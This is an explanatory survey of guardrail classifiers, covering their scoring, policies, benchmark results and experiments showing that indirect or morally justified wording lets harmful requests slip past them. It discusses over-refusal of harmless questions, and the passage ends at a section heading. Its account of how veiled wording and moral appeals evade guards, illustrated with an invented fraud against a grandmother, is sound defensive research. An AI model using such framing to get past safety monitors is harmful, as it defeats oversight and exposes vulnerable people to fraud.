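# How guardrail classifiers handle subtle moral framing and overtly harmful requests

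## What guardrail classifiers do and what makes a request subtle

A guardrail classifier, or guard, is a model that labels the text going into and coming out of a generative AI system as safe or unsafe. A separate target model, usually the large language model behind a chat assistant or an agent, writes the answers. Guards developed from the filters that websites use against abusive posts and comments. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released guards that anyone can download and run.

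Guardrail classifiers catch most requests that state a harmful aim bluntly, but far fewer that only imply it. It is less clear whether they also miss harmful requests that include a moral reason, because researchers have mostly tested either indirect wording in general or whether chat models refuse without a guardrail.

### From text to verdict

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a setup that checks both requests and replies. Suppose a man asks a chat assistant to help him trick his grandmother out of her savings. An input guard checks his message first. If it flags the message, the target model never receives it, which also saves the cost of running that model. Otherwise, the target model writes a reply, and an output guard checks it before the man sees it. This second check matters most for requests that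 look innocent but still draw a harmful answer, since the reply may state openly what the request only hinted at.

Some products run only one of the two checks, and a single guard can score a request and its reply in one call. Checking replies can delay them, because the system may have to hold the text back until the guard has finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a version of the team's guard that avoids this wait by labelling the reply piece by piece as the target model produces it.

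Most recent guards are language models fine-tuned to answer in a word or two. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), receives an instruction, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and a required output format. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, and Inan and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first word as the score.

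Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the step as a formula. The guard must answer Yes (the text violates the policy) or No, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word. The settings T and α control how confident the score looks: raising either pulls it towards one half. With T at 1 and α at 0, the formula reduces to the share of Yes in the two together. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No 0.60, the score is 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33.

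A guard flags a request when its score is above a chosen threshold. The request just described passes at a threshold of 0.5, but the guard flags it at 0.3. Guards that score each category separately usually take the highest category score as the score for the whole text. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had the guard Shieldstral answer ten questions about each social media post, one per type of harm, and passed a post if all ten scores were below 0.5. This rule does not add scores across categories, so a message that scores 0.4 for both fraud and harassment passes, just like one that scores 0.4 for fraud alone.

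A refusal by the target model is separate from a guardrail's decision. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the model writes its refusal as ordinary text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) contrasts this training with external filters. Training shifts what a model tends to say but guarantees nothing, while filters are easy to update but limited by their category lists and the finite set of examples behind them. Many developers use both. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, judges separately whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why with the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Refusing that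 question is a mistake, but the refusal contains no harm, so a check for harm alone would miss it.

The guard and the target model can each stop a harmful request, so harm gets through only when the guard passes the request and the model answers it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) calls this a leak. A guard that flags only what the target model would have refused anyway prevents no leaks, however well it scores on a test.

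### Kinds of guard

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is an early example. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, trained it to score text against five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, so labelling random prompts would have produced too few examples. They therefore also sent annotators the texts that an earlier version of the model had scored high or was least certain about. When trained on unbalanced data, the model could classify any sentence of the form "X is hateful" as hate, and an early version confidently labelled the words "black women" alone as hateful.

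A classifier of this type learns only from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has no access to the written policy and has to infer the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common.

Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also rely on labelled examples, but they start from a general language model, and each comes with a predefined set of categories. They differ in how deeply that set is built into the model. WildGuard's 13 types of risk, which fall under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses, shaped its training data but don't appear in its standard prompt, so they are present only in the model's weights. Qwen3Guard learned nine categories from more than a million examples. Llama Guard learned six from about 14,000 prompts and responses, but the list of categories is part of its input, so developers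 can edit it.

Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to judge requests only by the categories listed in its prompt. In training, they took examples that violated a category, deleted that category from the list, and changed the label from unsafe to safe. A guard that has learned this well will pass an overtly harmful request if no listed category covers it, as it was trained to do.

Other guards read a policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy and the text to classify, and writes out its reasoning before reaching a conclusion. Developers can therefore change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on these models describes two weaknesses. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, OpenAI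 first runs small, fast classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology, then passes only that content to the slower reasoning model.

IBM's Granite Guardian also belongs to this group. It gives a yes-or-no answer, with a confidence score, on whether a text meets a criterion. IBM supplies built-in criteria and lets users write their own, but warns that custom ones need testing. ShieldGemma also takes its guideline in the prompt, though its developers trained it on six harm types, and Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, consider it hard to adapt because it handles one policy at a time. A guard from the other group can also take a new policy in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* replaced one guard's native policy with that of the social network Bluesky just by passing new category definitions.

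The last group is hosted moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. The customer sends text over the internet and gets back scores or a verdict. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) models these services as computing a risk score, by a method the customer can't see, and comparing it with a set threshold. Inan and colleagues (2023) criticized the hosted tools of the time for enforcing one fixed policy and not distinguishing what a user asks from what an AI system replies. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard from the software company ServiceNow, repeated both criticisms.

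### What a policy covers

A guard's policy is the written list of content that developers train or instruct it to flag. Two policies that Artificial Analysis printed in full show how much they can differ. One comes with NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard and has 23 entries. Artificial Analysis wrote the other for use with gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Content | Nemotron list | Policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard |
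|---|---|---|
| Violence, weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm | Listed | Listed |
| Fraud | "Fraud/Deception" | Under criminal activity |
| Manipulation that breaks no law | "Manipulation" | Not listed |
| Other immoral conduct | "Immoral/Unethical" | Not listed |
| Unclear cases | "Needs Caution" | No separate label |
| Anything else | "Other" | Safe by definition |

The second policy is deliberately narrow. It covers crimes, physical and sexual harm, hate, hacking and breaches of privacy, and it classifies everything else as safe, including opinion and fiction. Guardrail classifiers that use this policy have no basis for flagging a lie that hurts someone but breaks no law.

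The Nemotron list has categories much better suited to moral matters, but they came from a small number of annotations. For Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset with the same category names, Ghosh and colleagues began with 12 core categories and told annotators to choose "Other" and describe the problem when none fitted. They later sorted these descriptions into nine additional categories, including "Immoral/Unethical" and "Manipulation". The annotators therefore did see a need for a moral category, but they seldom used it, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the nine as sparse. The Nemotron prompt gives the category names without definitions, so the guard has little evidence of what "Immoral/Unethical" means.

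Annotators used "Needs Caution" when they could not tell from the context whether a text was safe. Developers can treat these texts as unsafe to train a defensive guard, or as safe to train a permissive one. Ghosh and colleagues treated them as safe in every experiment they reported, so their guards were trained to pass texts that annotators had been unsure about. Qwen3Guard has a comparable middle label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. The Qwen team defined it as content whose harm depends on context or on which policy applies. To find examples, however, they trained two models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe text, one leaning strict and one lenient, and labelled as controversial whatever the two classified differently. The label therefore reflects disagreement between models, which does not necessarily match moral disagreement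 among people.

Even an explicit moral category can include few examples of subtle wrongdoing. Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" covers any immoral conduct that is not illegal, but nearly all the examples in its definition are kinds of speech, such as insults, hate speech and defamation. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) defines unethical behaviour as "actions that violate moral or legal standards", and its example for annotators was a bank theft. Both definitions leave room for a quiet betrayal within a family but give the guard little help in recognising one.

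### Four meanings of "subtle"

Writers on guardrail classifiers call at least four things "subtle", and the right verdict is not the same for all of them. This section illustrates them with invented cases about families and money.

A request may leave a harmful aim implied. The grandson who is after the savings might ask only which reasons for a loan an elderly relative is unlikely to question. Karne uses "explicitness" to mean how directly a request states its aim, whatever that aim is. To study it, Karne wrote a set of harmful requests at three levels each, indirect, direct and blunt, and had both language models and people check that the intent stayed the same. The check is necessary because the intent behind a single indirect sentence is seldom clear. For example, a bank employee drafting a leaflet against fraud could ask the grandson's question word for word.

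A user may also state the aim openly and defend it. Here the grandson says that he means to trick his grandmother, and adds that she bought houses for his cousins and never gave him a penny, so taking the money only evens things out. His wording is as explicit as before, but he has added a moral appeal, a moral reason for granting this particular request. A guard whose policy covers fraud should flag the message regardless. Karne points out that earlier studies of this general sort of persuasive rewording measured only the target model, so they show what chat models agree to but not what a guard would have flagged.

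The third meaning concerns conduct that is wrong but outside the policy. Suppose a woman asks how to make her sister feel guilty enough to pay for a holiday. A guard using the Nemotron list could flag this as manipulation, but under the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote, the correct label is safe. A better classifier applying that policy would also label the request safe, so changing the result would require changing the policy.

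Lastly, a sincere moral question can sound alarming but be harmless. A daughter might ask whether it would be wrong to move her mother's savings without telling her, because the mother has dementia and keeps sending money to swindlers. The message involves secrecy, a vulnerable parent and a bank account, but blocking it would be over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of a harmless request. Developers try to prevent this with hard negatives, harmless training examples made to resemble harmful ones. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write such prompts for WildGuard. However, some policies could encourage over-refusal. *Libra* (2025), a safeguard project for Chinese-language content, has a safety rule to stay out of moral debates and avoid value judgments, which, read literally, discourages giving the daughter a frank answer.

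The justified fraud and the daughter's question both use moral framing, which means presenting a request in terms of right, wrong, duty or virtue, sincerely or not. Both involve a relative's money, a plan to act without her knowledge, and a reason why it might be fair or kind. A guard that treated moral language as a warning sign would block the daughter's question, while one that treated it as a sign of safety would allow the grandson's request. How explicit a request is can vary independently of its moral framing. If a researcher softens the wording of a blunt request and adds a moral appeal in the same step, either change could be the reason the guard misses it.

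Guardrail classifiers that cover moral appeals usually treat them as jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get a model past its safety training. Granite Guardian's annotation guide illustrates jailbreaking with a request for hacking help from someone who claims to be saving humanity. Its annotators agreed less about jailbreaking in prompts (a score of 0.725) than about unethical behaviour (0.894), so manipulation seems to have been harder to recognise. AprielGuard separately classifies whether the content is unsafe and whether the prompt is adversarial, so a prompt can be adversarial but safe, or unsafe but not adversarial. A sincere but mistaken moral argument for doing harm fits the second description better.

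Moral foundations theory, from psychology, offers a way to sort moral appeals by their content. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set it out in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others then developed it. It holds that moral judgment draws on a small number of intuitive concerns that people in all cultures share but weigh differently. The standard list has five: care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus subversion, and sanctity versus degradation. Later versions split fairness into equality and proportionality or propose adding liberty, and critics dispute both the number of concerns and the reasons for choosing them over others. The theory describes moral appeals without evaluating them, which makes it useful as a checklist for work on guards. The grandson's excuse rests on fairness, and he could as easily have pleaded loyalty to a brother in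 debt. The checklist also shows that the policies above deal overwhelmingly with harm. The Nemotron list has no entry for disloyalty, so a guard could flag it only under "Immoral/Unethical" or "Other".

### How researchers count errors

Take a guard that screens 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
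| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. (Some authors report the complement, 95%, as specificity.) Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, 0.71 here, and it is low whenever either one is low.

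Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% for this guard, but a guard that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Precision also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If only 0.04% of traffic were harmful, the rate at which Markov and colleagues found self-harm, the same guard, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged, would flag 320 harmful requests in a million along with nearly 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 150 would be correct.

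All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. For example, if two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

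AUROC can hide the failure that matters most for subtle requests, which is that the guard doesn't flag them. If every indirect request scores 0.3 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1, but a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the indirect requests. Karne therefore sets one threshold for each guard so that it flags 1% of a large pool of harmless prompts, and reports recall at that threshold separately for requests the target model answers and requests it refuses.

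All of these counts also depend on someone knowing which requests are harmful. Three people labelled each item in the WildGuard test set, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Rao and colleagues settled most disputes by majority vote and dropped the items on which no two annotators agreed. The annotators of Aegis 2.0 agreed about 74% of the time. When a guard disagrees with a test set's label on a borderline moral case, the disagreement counts as the guard's error, even if a third of the people who read the request would have agreed with the guard.

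## Scores on standard test sets

Developers usually test a guard on prompts already labelled safe or unsafe and count how often its verdicts match the labels. Most leading guards catch nearly everything in test sets of blunt requests, but several do much worse on new prompts or indirect wording. None of the test sets below marks which requests come with a moral reason, so the scores measure how guards handle harmful content in general and, in a few cases, indirect wording.

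### How a comparison works

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested specialist guards, a hosted moderation service and two general language models on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. It partnered with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic |
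| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | A mixture of synthetic and human-written prompts |
| XSTest | 450 | Handwritten prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, for testing over-refusal |

The classifiers received only the user's prompt. Artificial Analysis converted each classifier output to safe or unsafe, calculated F1 for each test set, and averaged the three scores with equal weight so that ToxicChat would not dominate.

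F1 also depends on how common unsafe prompts are, which makes such an average hard to interpret. A guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both test sets would score about 0.65 on ToxicChat, where unsafe prompts are rare, and 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe.

Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for the guards that read their rules at run time and used it on all three test sets, but the people who labelled those sets used different rules. A guard can therefore follow its instructions correctly and still be scored as wrong. ShieldGemma, for example, received a guideline covering more kinds of harm than the four its developers advertise.

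Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guard is best. Some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis suggested that a clinical tool should favour recall, while a consumer chat product can tolerate a few misses.

### Blunt requests and everyday toxicity

A larger comparison shows how much a guard's score depends on the test material. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests written to test AI models, and BeaverTails contains samples that people labelled by type of harm. The fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, supplied 85% of the samples and contains naturally occurring text scored automatically for toxicity.

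The table shows seven of the guards. Its false positive rates are calculated from the counts of right and wrong verdicts that Harsh and colleagues published.

| Guard | Recall, all samples | False positive rate | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 100% | 80% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77% | 39% | 99% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 41% | 100% | 67% |
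| Granite Guardian | 69% | 36% | 99% | 62% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 26% | 82% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 27% | 92% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 21% | 81% | 20% |

On HarmBench, seven of the 14 guards caught at least 98% of the requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of them but only 33% overall, because most of the samples came from RealToxicityPrompts. The overall figure therefore greatly understates how well it handles blunt requests.

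Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by recall, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. The top-ranked guards also raised many false alarms, and Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the samples labelled safe. Because 55% of the samples were unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards.

Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered the guard's recall from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth, but raised its precision from 69% to 89%. Qwen3Guard gave this label to 44% of the harmful samples it caught. On subtle material, how an operator treats the middle label could matter more than the choice of guard.

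The toxicity labels are uncertain too. Harsh and colleagues used scores from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, and labelled a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of all samples would have been unsafe, and at 0.7, 24%. The leading guards ranked in the same order at every cut-off, but Llama Guard's recall ranged from 25% to 50%. Each score was also an average of the scores for a prompt and the text that originally followed it. The comparison tested guards on prompts only, so some labels may reflect text that the guards were not given.

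Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of harmful samples in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones, and suggest that it relies on keywords. However, these categories may not separate overt harm from subtle harm. The first figure equals Llama Guard's average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second nearly equals its average for harassment, profanity and threats. If those are the groups, "implicit" includes swearing, which is overt. Llama Guard's list of categories has no entry for profanity, so many of these misses could come from its policy rather than from difficulty detecting implied harm.

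The comparison is even less informative about moral wrongdoing. Harsh and colleagues removed financial crime and non-violent unethical behaviour from the data because they fell outside their definition of safety. This would exclude, for example, a request for help cheating a grandmother out of her savings.

### New prompts and indirect wording

A guard may do well on public test prompts because those prompts, or similar ones, were in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards for this effect on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. In most of the public harmful prompts the aim was explicit, while most of the new ones placed it in a plausible setting without naming the harm.

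Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Every guard in Young's breakdown did worse on the new prompts, with drops of 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

The two groups differ both in novelty and in how many harmless prompts they contain. The public group has 500, which most guards correctly pass, while the new group has only ten. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore look better on the public group. Young's totals allow an estimate of recall on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts.

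| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of each group, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless messages.

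Young concluded that Granite Guardian 3.2 generalised best, but its steadiness seems to come from often failing to classify prompts. It gave the right verdict on half of the harmful prompts and wrongly passed only 12.5%, apparently leaving the other 37.5% without a usable verdict. In 11% of all cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, as did one of NVIDIA's guards in 14% of cases. An operator would need to decide what happens when a guard returns something other than a label.

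The study can't show why the other guards did worse. Young suggests they may have been trained on the public prompts, but says this can't be proved and that they may just have adapted to a familiar style. The new prompts came from the study itself, so they may favour wording that seemed likely to work. With only 145 of them, the margin of error is about eight points. Some of the labels are also questionable. One of Young's examples of a hard case is a plain question about defensive security measures, which many harmless users might ask.

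A European Commission study controlled for content better by rewording the same requests. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) took 100 very unsafe prompts and wrote a veiled version of each by hand, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. They gave both versions to 13 guards and to one general language model, which they ran under two instructions. Averaged over these 15 setups, the miss rate rose from about 7% for the plain prompts to about 30% for the veiled ones.

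This is stronger evidence than Young's that wording itself matters, because the underlying requests stayed the same. The test covered only indirect wording, not moral appeals. Individual guards missed between 3% and 51% of the veiled prompts, so some did well. But Bassani and Sanchez did not write veiled versions of harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the best guards understood the hints or simply flagged unusual phrasing. They also warn that guards may do worse on requests less extreme than the 100 they used.

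### Who decides what counts as unsafe

In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 datasets to try to cover subtle harm. The result, GuardEval, has more than 130,000 prompts with 106 detailed categories. Its sources include collections about social norms and everyday ethics, which most tests of guards leave out. They trained their own guard, GGuard, on part of the data. On the held-out test set, they report a macro F1 of 0.83 for GGuard, 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard.

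The test set for that result has nearly 6,000 samples, labelled only as safe or unsafe rather than by the 106 categories, because Machlovi and colleagues judged scores on narrow categories unreliable. A guard can therefore get a perfect score without recognising what is wrong with a request.

The reported macro F1 of 0.83 also conflicts with Machlovi and colleagues' detailed results. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for finding unsafe prompts and one for finding safe prompts. They give these as 0.828 and 0.723, which average 0.776. The 0.83 is close to the score for unsafe prompts alone, so GGuard's lead over the other two may be smaller than it looks.

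Machlovi and colleagues combined datasets with different rules by labelling a prompt unsafe if any of its sources had. For ambiguous or conflicting cases, they took a vote among the original label, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard, and dropped the prompts that the vote could not settle. Both models were also being tested, so they helped decide some of the labels they were scored against. Dropping the unresolved prompts probably also made the test less subtle, since reasonable judges differ on those cases.

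The printed examples show how strange a combined label can be. A prompt asking for a plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal counts as unsafe, while one asking for the home address of a well-known chief executive counts as safe. In a third prompt, which came from a dataset about social norms, a user asks what the assistant thinks of their attraction to a relative. It counts as unsafe under the heading "Immoral", though the user is asking only for an opinion. Llama Guard classified this prompt as safe, which counts as a miss even though its policy gives little basis for flagging it.

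Guards also often disagree with one another. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on about 308,000 sentences from web pages and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a guard from an academic project, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

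Differences between the classifiers' policies explain part of the gap. When they judged sentences that four older toxicity filters had all passed, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were about intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe verdicts were about toxicity and how groups are represented, while Qwen3Guard's were spread over illegal acts, politics, sex and unethical behaviour.

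Agreement between guards doesn't show that they are right. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each had a kappa of about 0.50 with a list of sexual words that ignores context, so they may agree partly because they react to the same vocabulary. Stranisci and colleagues asked two students to review 500 of the sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guards flagged.

That figure needs some caution because the students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46), and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems had disagreed. The students were also deciding whether a document should be removed, not whether a chat assistant should answer a request. Still, the audit suggests that guards can respond to alarming words in text that people find acceptable.

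### What an average hides

A guard's average score depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. Bassani and Sanchez found that guards caught, on average, 93% of plain harmful requests and 70% of veiled ones. A guard with those rates would have a recall of about 92% on a test set in which 5% of the harmful requests are veiled. If half of the harmful requests from real users were veiled, its recall in use would be 81.5%, so the published score would overstate what the operator should expect by about 10 percentage points.

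Standard test sets probably lean towards blunt wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that safety datasets overuse "triggering cues", which are overtly negative or sensitive words and phrases that real attackers would tend to avoid.

Training data that resembles the test can also raise a score. In the comparison by Machlovi and colleagues, WildGuard scored 0.889 on its developers' own test set and 0.278 on GuardEval. The GuardEval score is suspiciously low. About 60% of GuardEval's test prompts are unsafe, judging by the published precision and recall, so a guard that labeled every prompt safe would have a macro F1 of about 0.29. Some of the drop may therefore come from how Machlovi and colleagues prompted WildGuard or interpreted its answers.

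GGuard had a similar advantage on GuardEval because its training and test data came from the same 13 sources. On five outside test sets, its average lead over OpenAI's moderation model was 0.08, down from 0.19 on GuardEval, and its lead over Llama Guard was about 0.13, down from 0.22. Llama Guard scored higher than GGuard on XSTest, and OpenAI's model did so on two of the others. GGuard still had the best average, so the broader training data seems to have helped, but by much less than its GuardEval lead suggests.

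An average over subjects can also hide large gaps. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards against rules from more than 150 real policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law, education and human resources. They had language models write examples that broke a particular rule, then rewrite them into safe examples on the same topic, so that a guard could not do well just by spotting a sensitive subject.

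| Guard | Recall, cybersecurity | Recall, education | Recall, EU data protection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90% | 84% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 23% | 3% |

Llama Guard 4 is fairly good at recognising cyberattacks but rarely recognises breaches of data protection law, so an average score would make it look mediocre across all categories. The education rules cover academic dishonesty and biased teaching material, among other things, which are closer to everyday wrongdoing than weapons or malware. A guard's record on violent crime is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a subtle deception. However, language models wrote the examples, which may not match what people write.

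The same problem can arise within a single test. GGuard labelled 82% of the replies in GuardEval correctly but caught only 46% of the unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy was much higher because most of the replies were safe and it recognised 95% of those. Machlovi and colleagues report both figures, but a reader who saw only the overall accuracy would not know how many unsafe replies GGuard missed. Missing them is a serious weakness in a guard meant to catch subtle harm, which sometimes shows only in the reply.

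Standard scores also give equal credit for every harmful request that a guard flags, including those that the target model would have refused anyway. Young notes that existing test sets often emphasise such obvious requests. If the target model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers ten, a guard that flags only the 90 has a recall of 90% but blocks none of the requests that the model would answer, while a guard that flags only the other ten has a recall of 10% and blocks all of them. Most comparisons never run the target model, so they cannot measure recall on the requests it answers and would rank the first guard far higher.

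## Experiments that reword the same harmful request

Karne's September 2026 study is the most direct comparison of subtle and overt requests. It used three wordings of each of 647 harmful requests and tested every version on a target model and several guards. As the wording went from blunt to indirect, the model answered far more requests and every guard flagged fewer. The study varied how openly a request states its aim, but it was not designed to test moral appeals.

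### Writing the three versions

The requests came from three public collections: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. An indirect version of a request leaves the aim implied. A direct version names the act in neutral language, without stated malice. A blunt version is open about the harm and may also mention the victim or that the act is illegal.

Karne kept each original request at the level that matched its wording and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write versions at the other two levels. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and only 14 indirect, which supports the suspicion that standard test sets lean heavily towards overt wording. The model therefore wrote nearly all of the indirect versions, and these may differ from what people with harmful aims would type.

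The experiment depends on the request staying the same across all three versions. Two language models compared each new version with the original and rated its explicitness from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set only if both models classified the request as unchanged and the average rating rose by at least two points at each step. Of the 647 sets, 242 took more than one attempt. The average ratings for the accepted versions were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1.

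Two people then checked 100 of the sets, with the versions in shuffled order. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling the direct version from the blunt one, and put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore sound, but differences between the direct and blunt versions deserve less weight.

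The 647 requests are also a selection from an original 714. Karne dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle, most of them about biology, and 24 whose direct and blunt versions were little more than paraphrases of each other. Some harmful requests have no softer version because what they assert is harmful however it is worded. The results apply to requests that a person could plausibly make indirectly.

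### What the model answered and the guards flagged

The target model was Google's open model Gemma-4-31B. Chat models can reply differently each time, so Karne sent every version eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. A second language model labelled the replies, and two people checked 300 of them. Most of their disagreements with the labels were over replies labelled evasive that they thought gave harmful help. The counts of answered requests are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

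Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

The four guards read only the text of the request. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold for all three levels. This gave the guards the same false positive rate on those prompts, which makes their flag rates easier to compare than at their default settings.

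| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B answers | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard flags | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard flags | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard flags | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Most of the rise in flag rates occurs between the indirect and direct versions. The direct versions contain no lurid language or stated malice, yet the guards flagged 74% to 89% of them. So the guards could detect harmful requests without open malice, but they detected them much more often when the request named the act.

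Length is an unlikely explanation. The typical indirect version was 46 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with 32 for the blunt version and 20 for the direct one. If greater length made guards miss requests, they would have flagged fewer blunt versions than direct ones, but they flagged more.

The guards still tended to score indirect harmful requests higher than ordinary prompts. WildGuard's AUROC for the indirect versions was 0.96, but it missed 46% of them at the chosen threshold.

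The flatter results for gpt-oss-safeguard should be read with caution, because numerical noise decided some verdicts. Nearly all of the guard's high scores were so close to 1 that the threshold had to be set within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict when Karne ran the guard again, so the published figures are majority votes over three runs. Its 76% on blunt requests may reflect this extreme threshold more than any difficulty recognising overt harm.

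Bassani and Sanchez found an average miss rate of 30% for veiled requests. The four guards Karne tested missed between 41% and 85% of the indirect versions. The two studies used different requests, guards and thresholds, so it is uncertain how much detection drops. In both studies, the same request was harder to catch when its harmful aim was implied instead of stated.

### Recall on the requests the model answers

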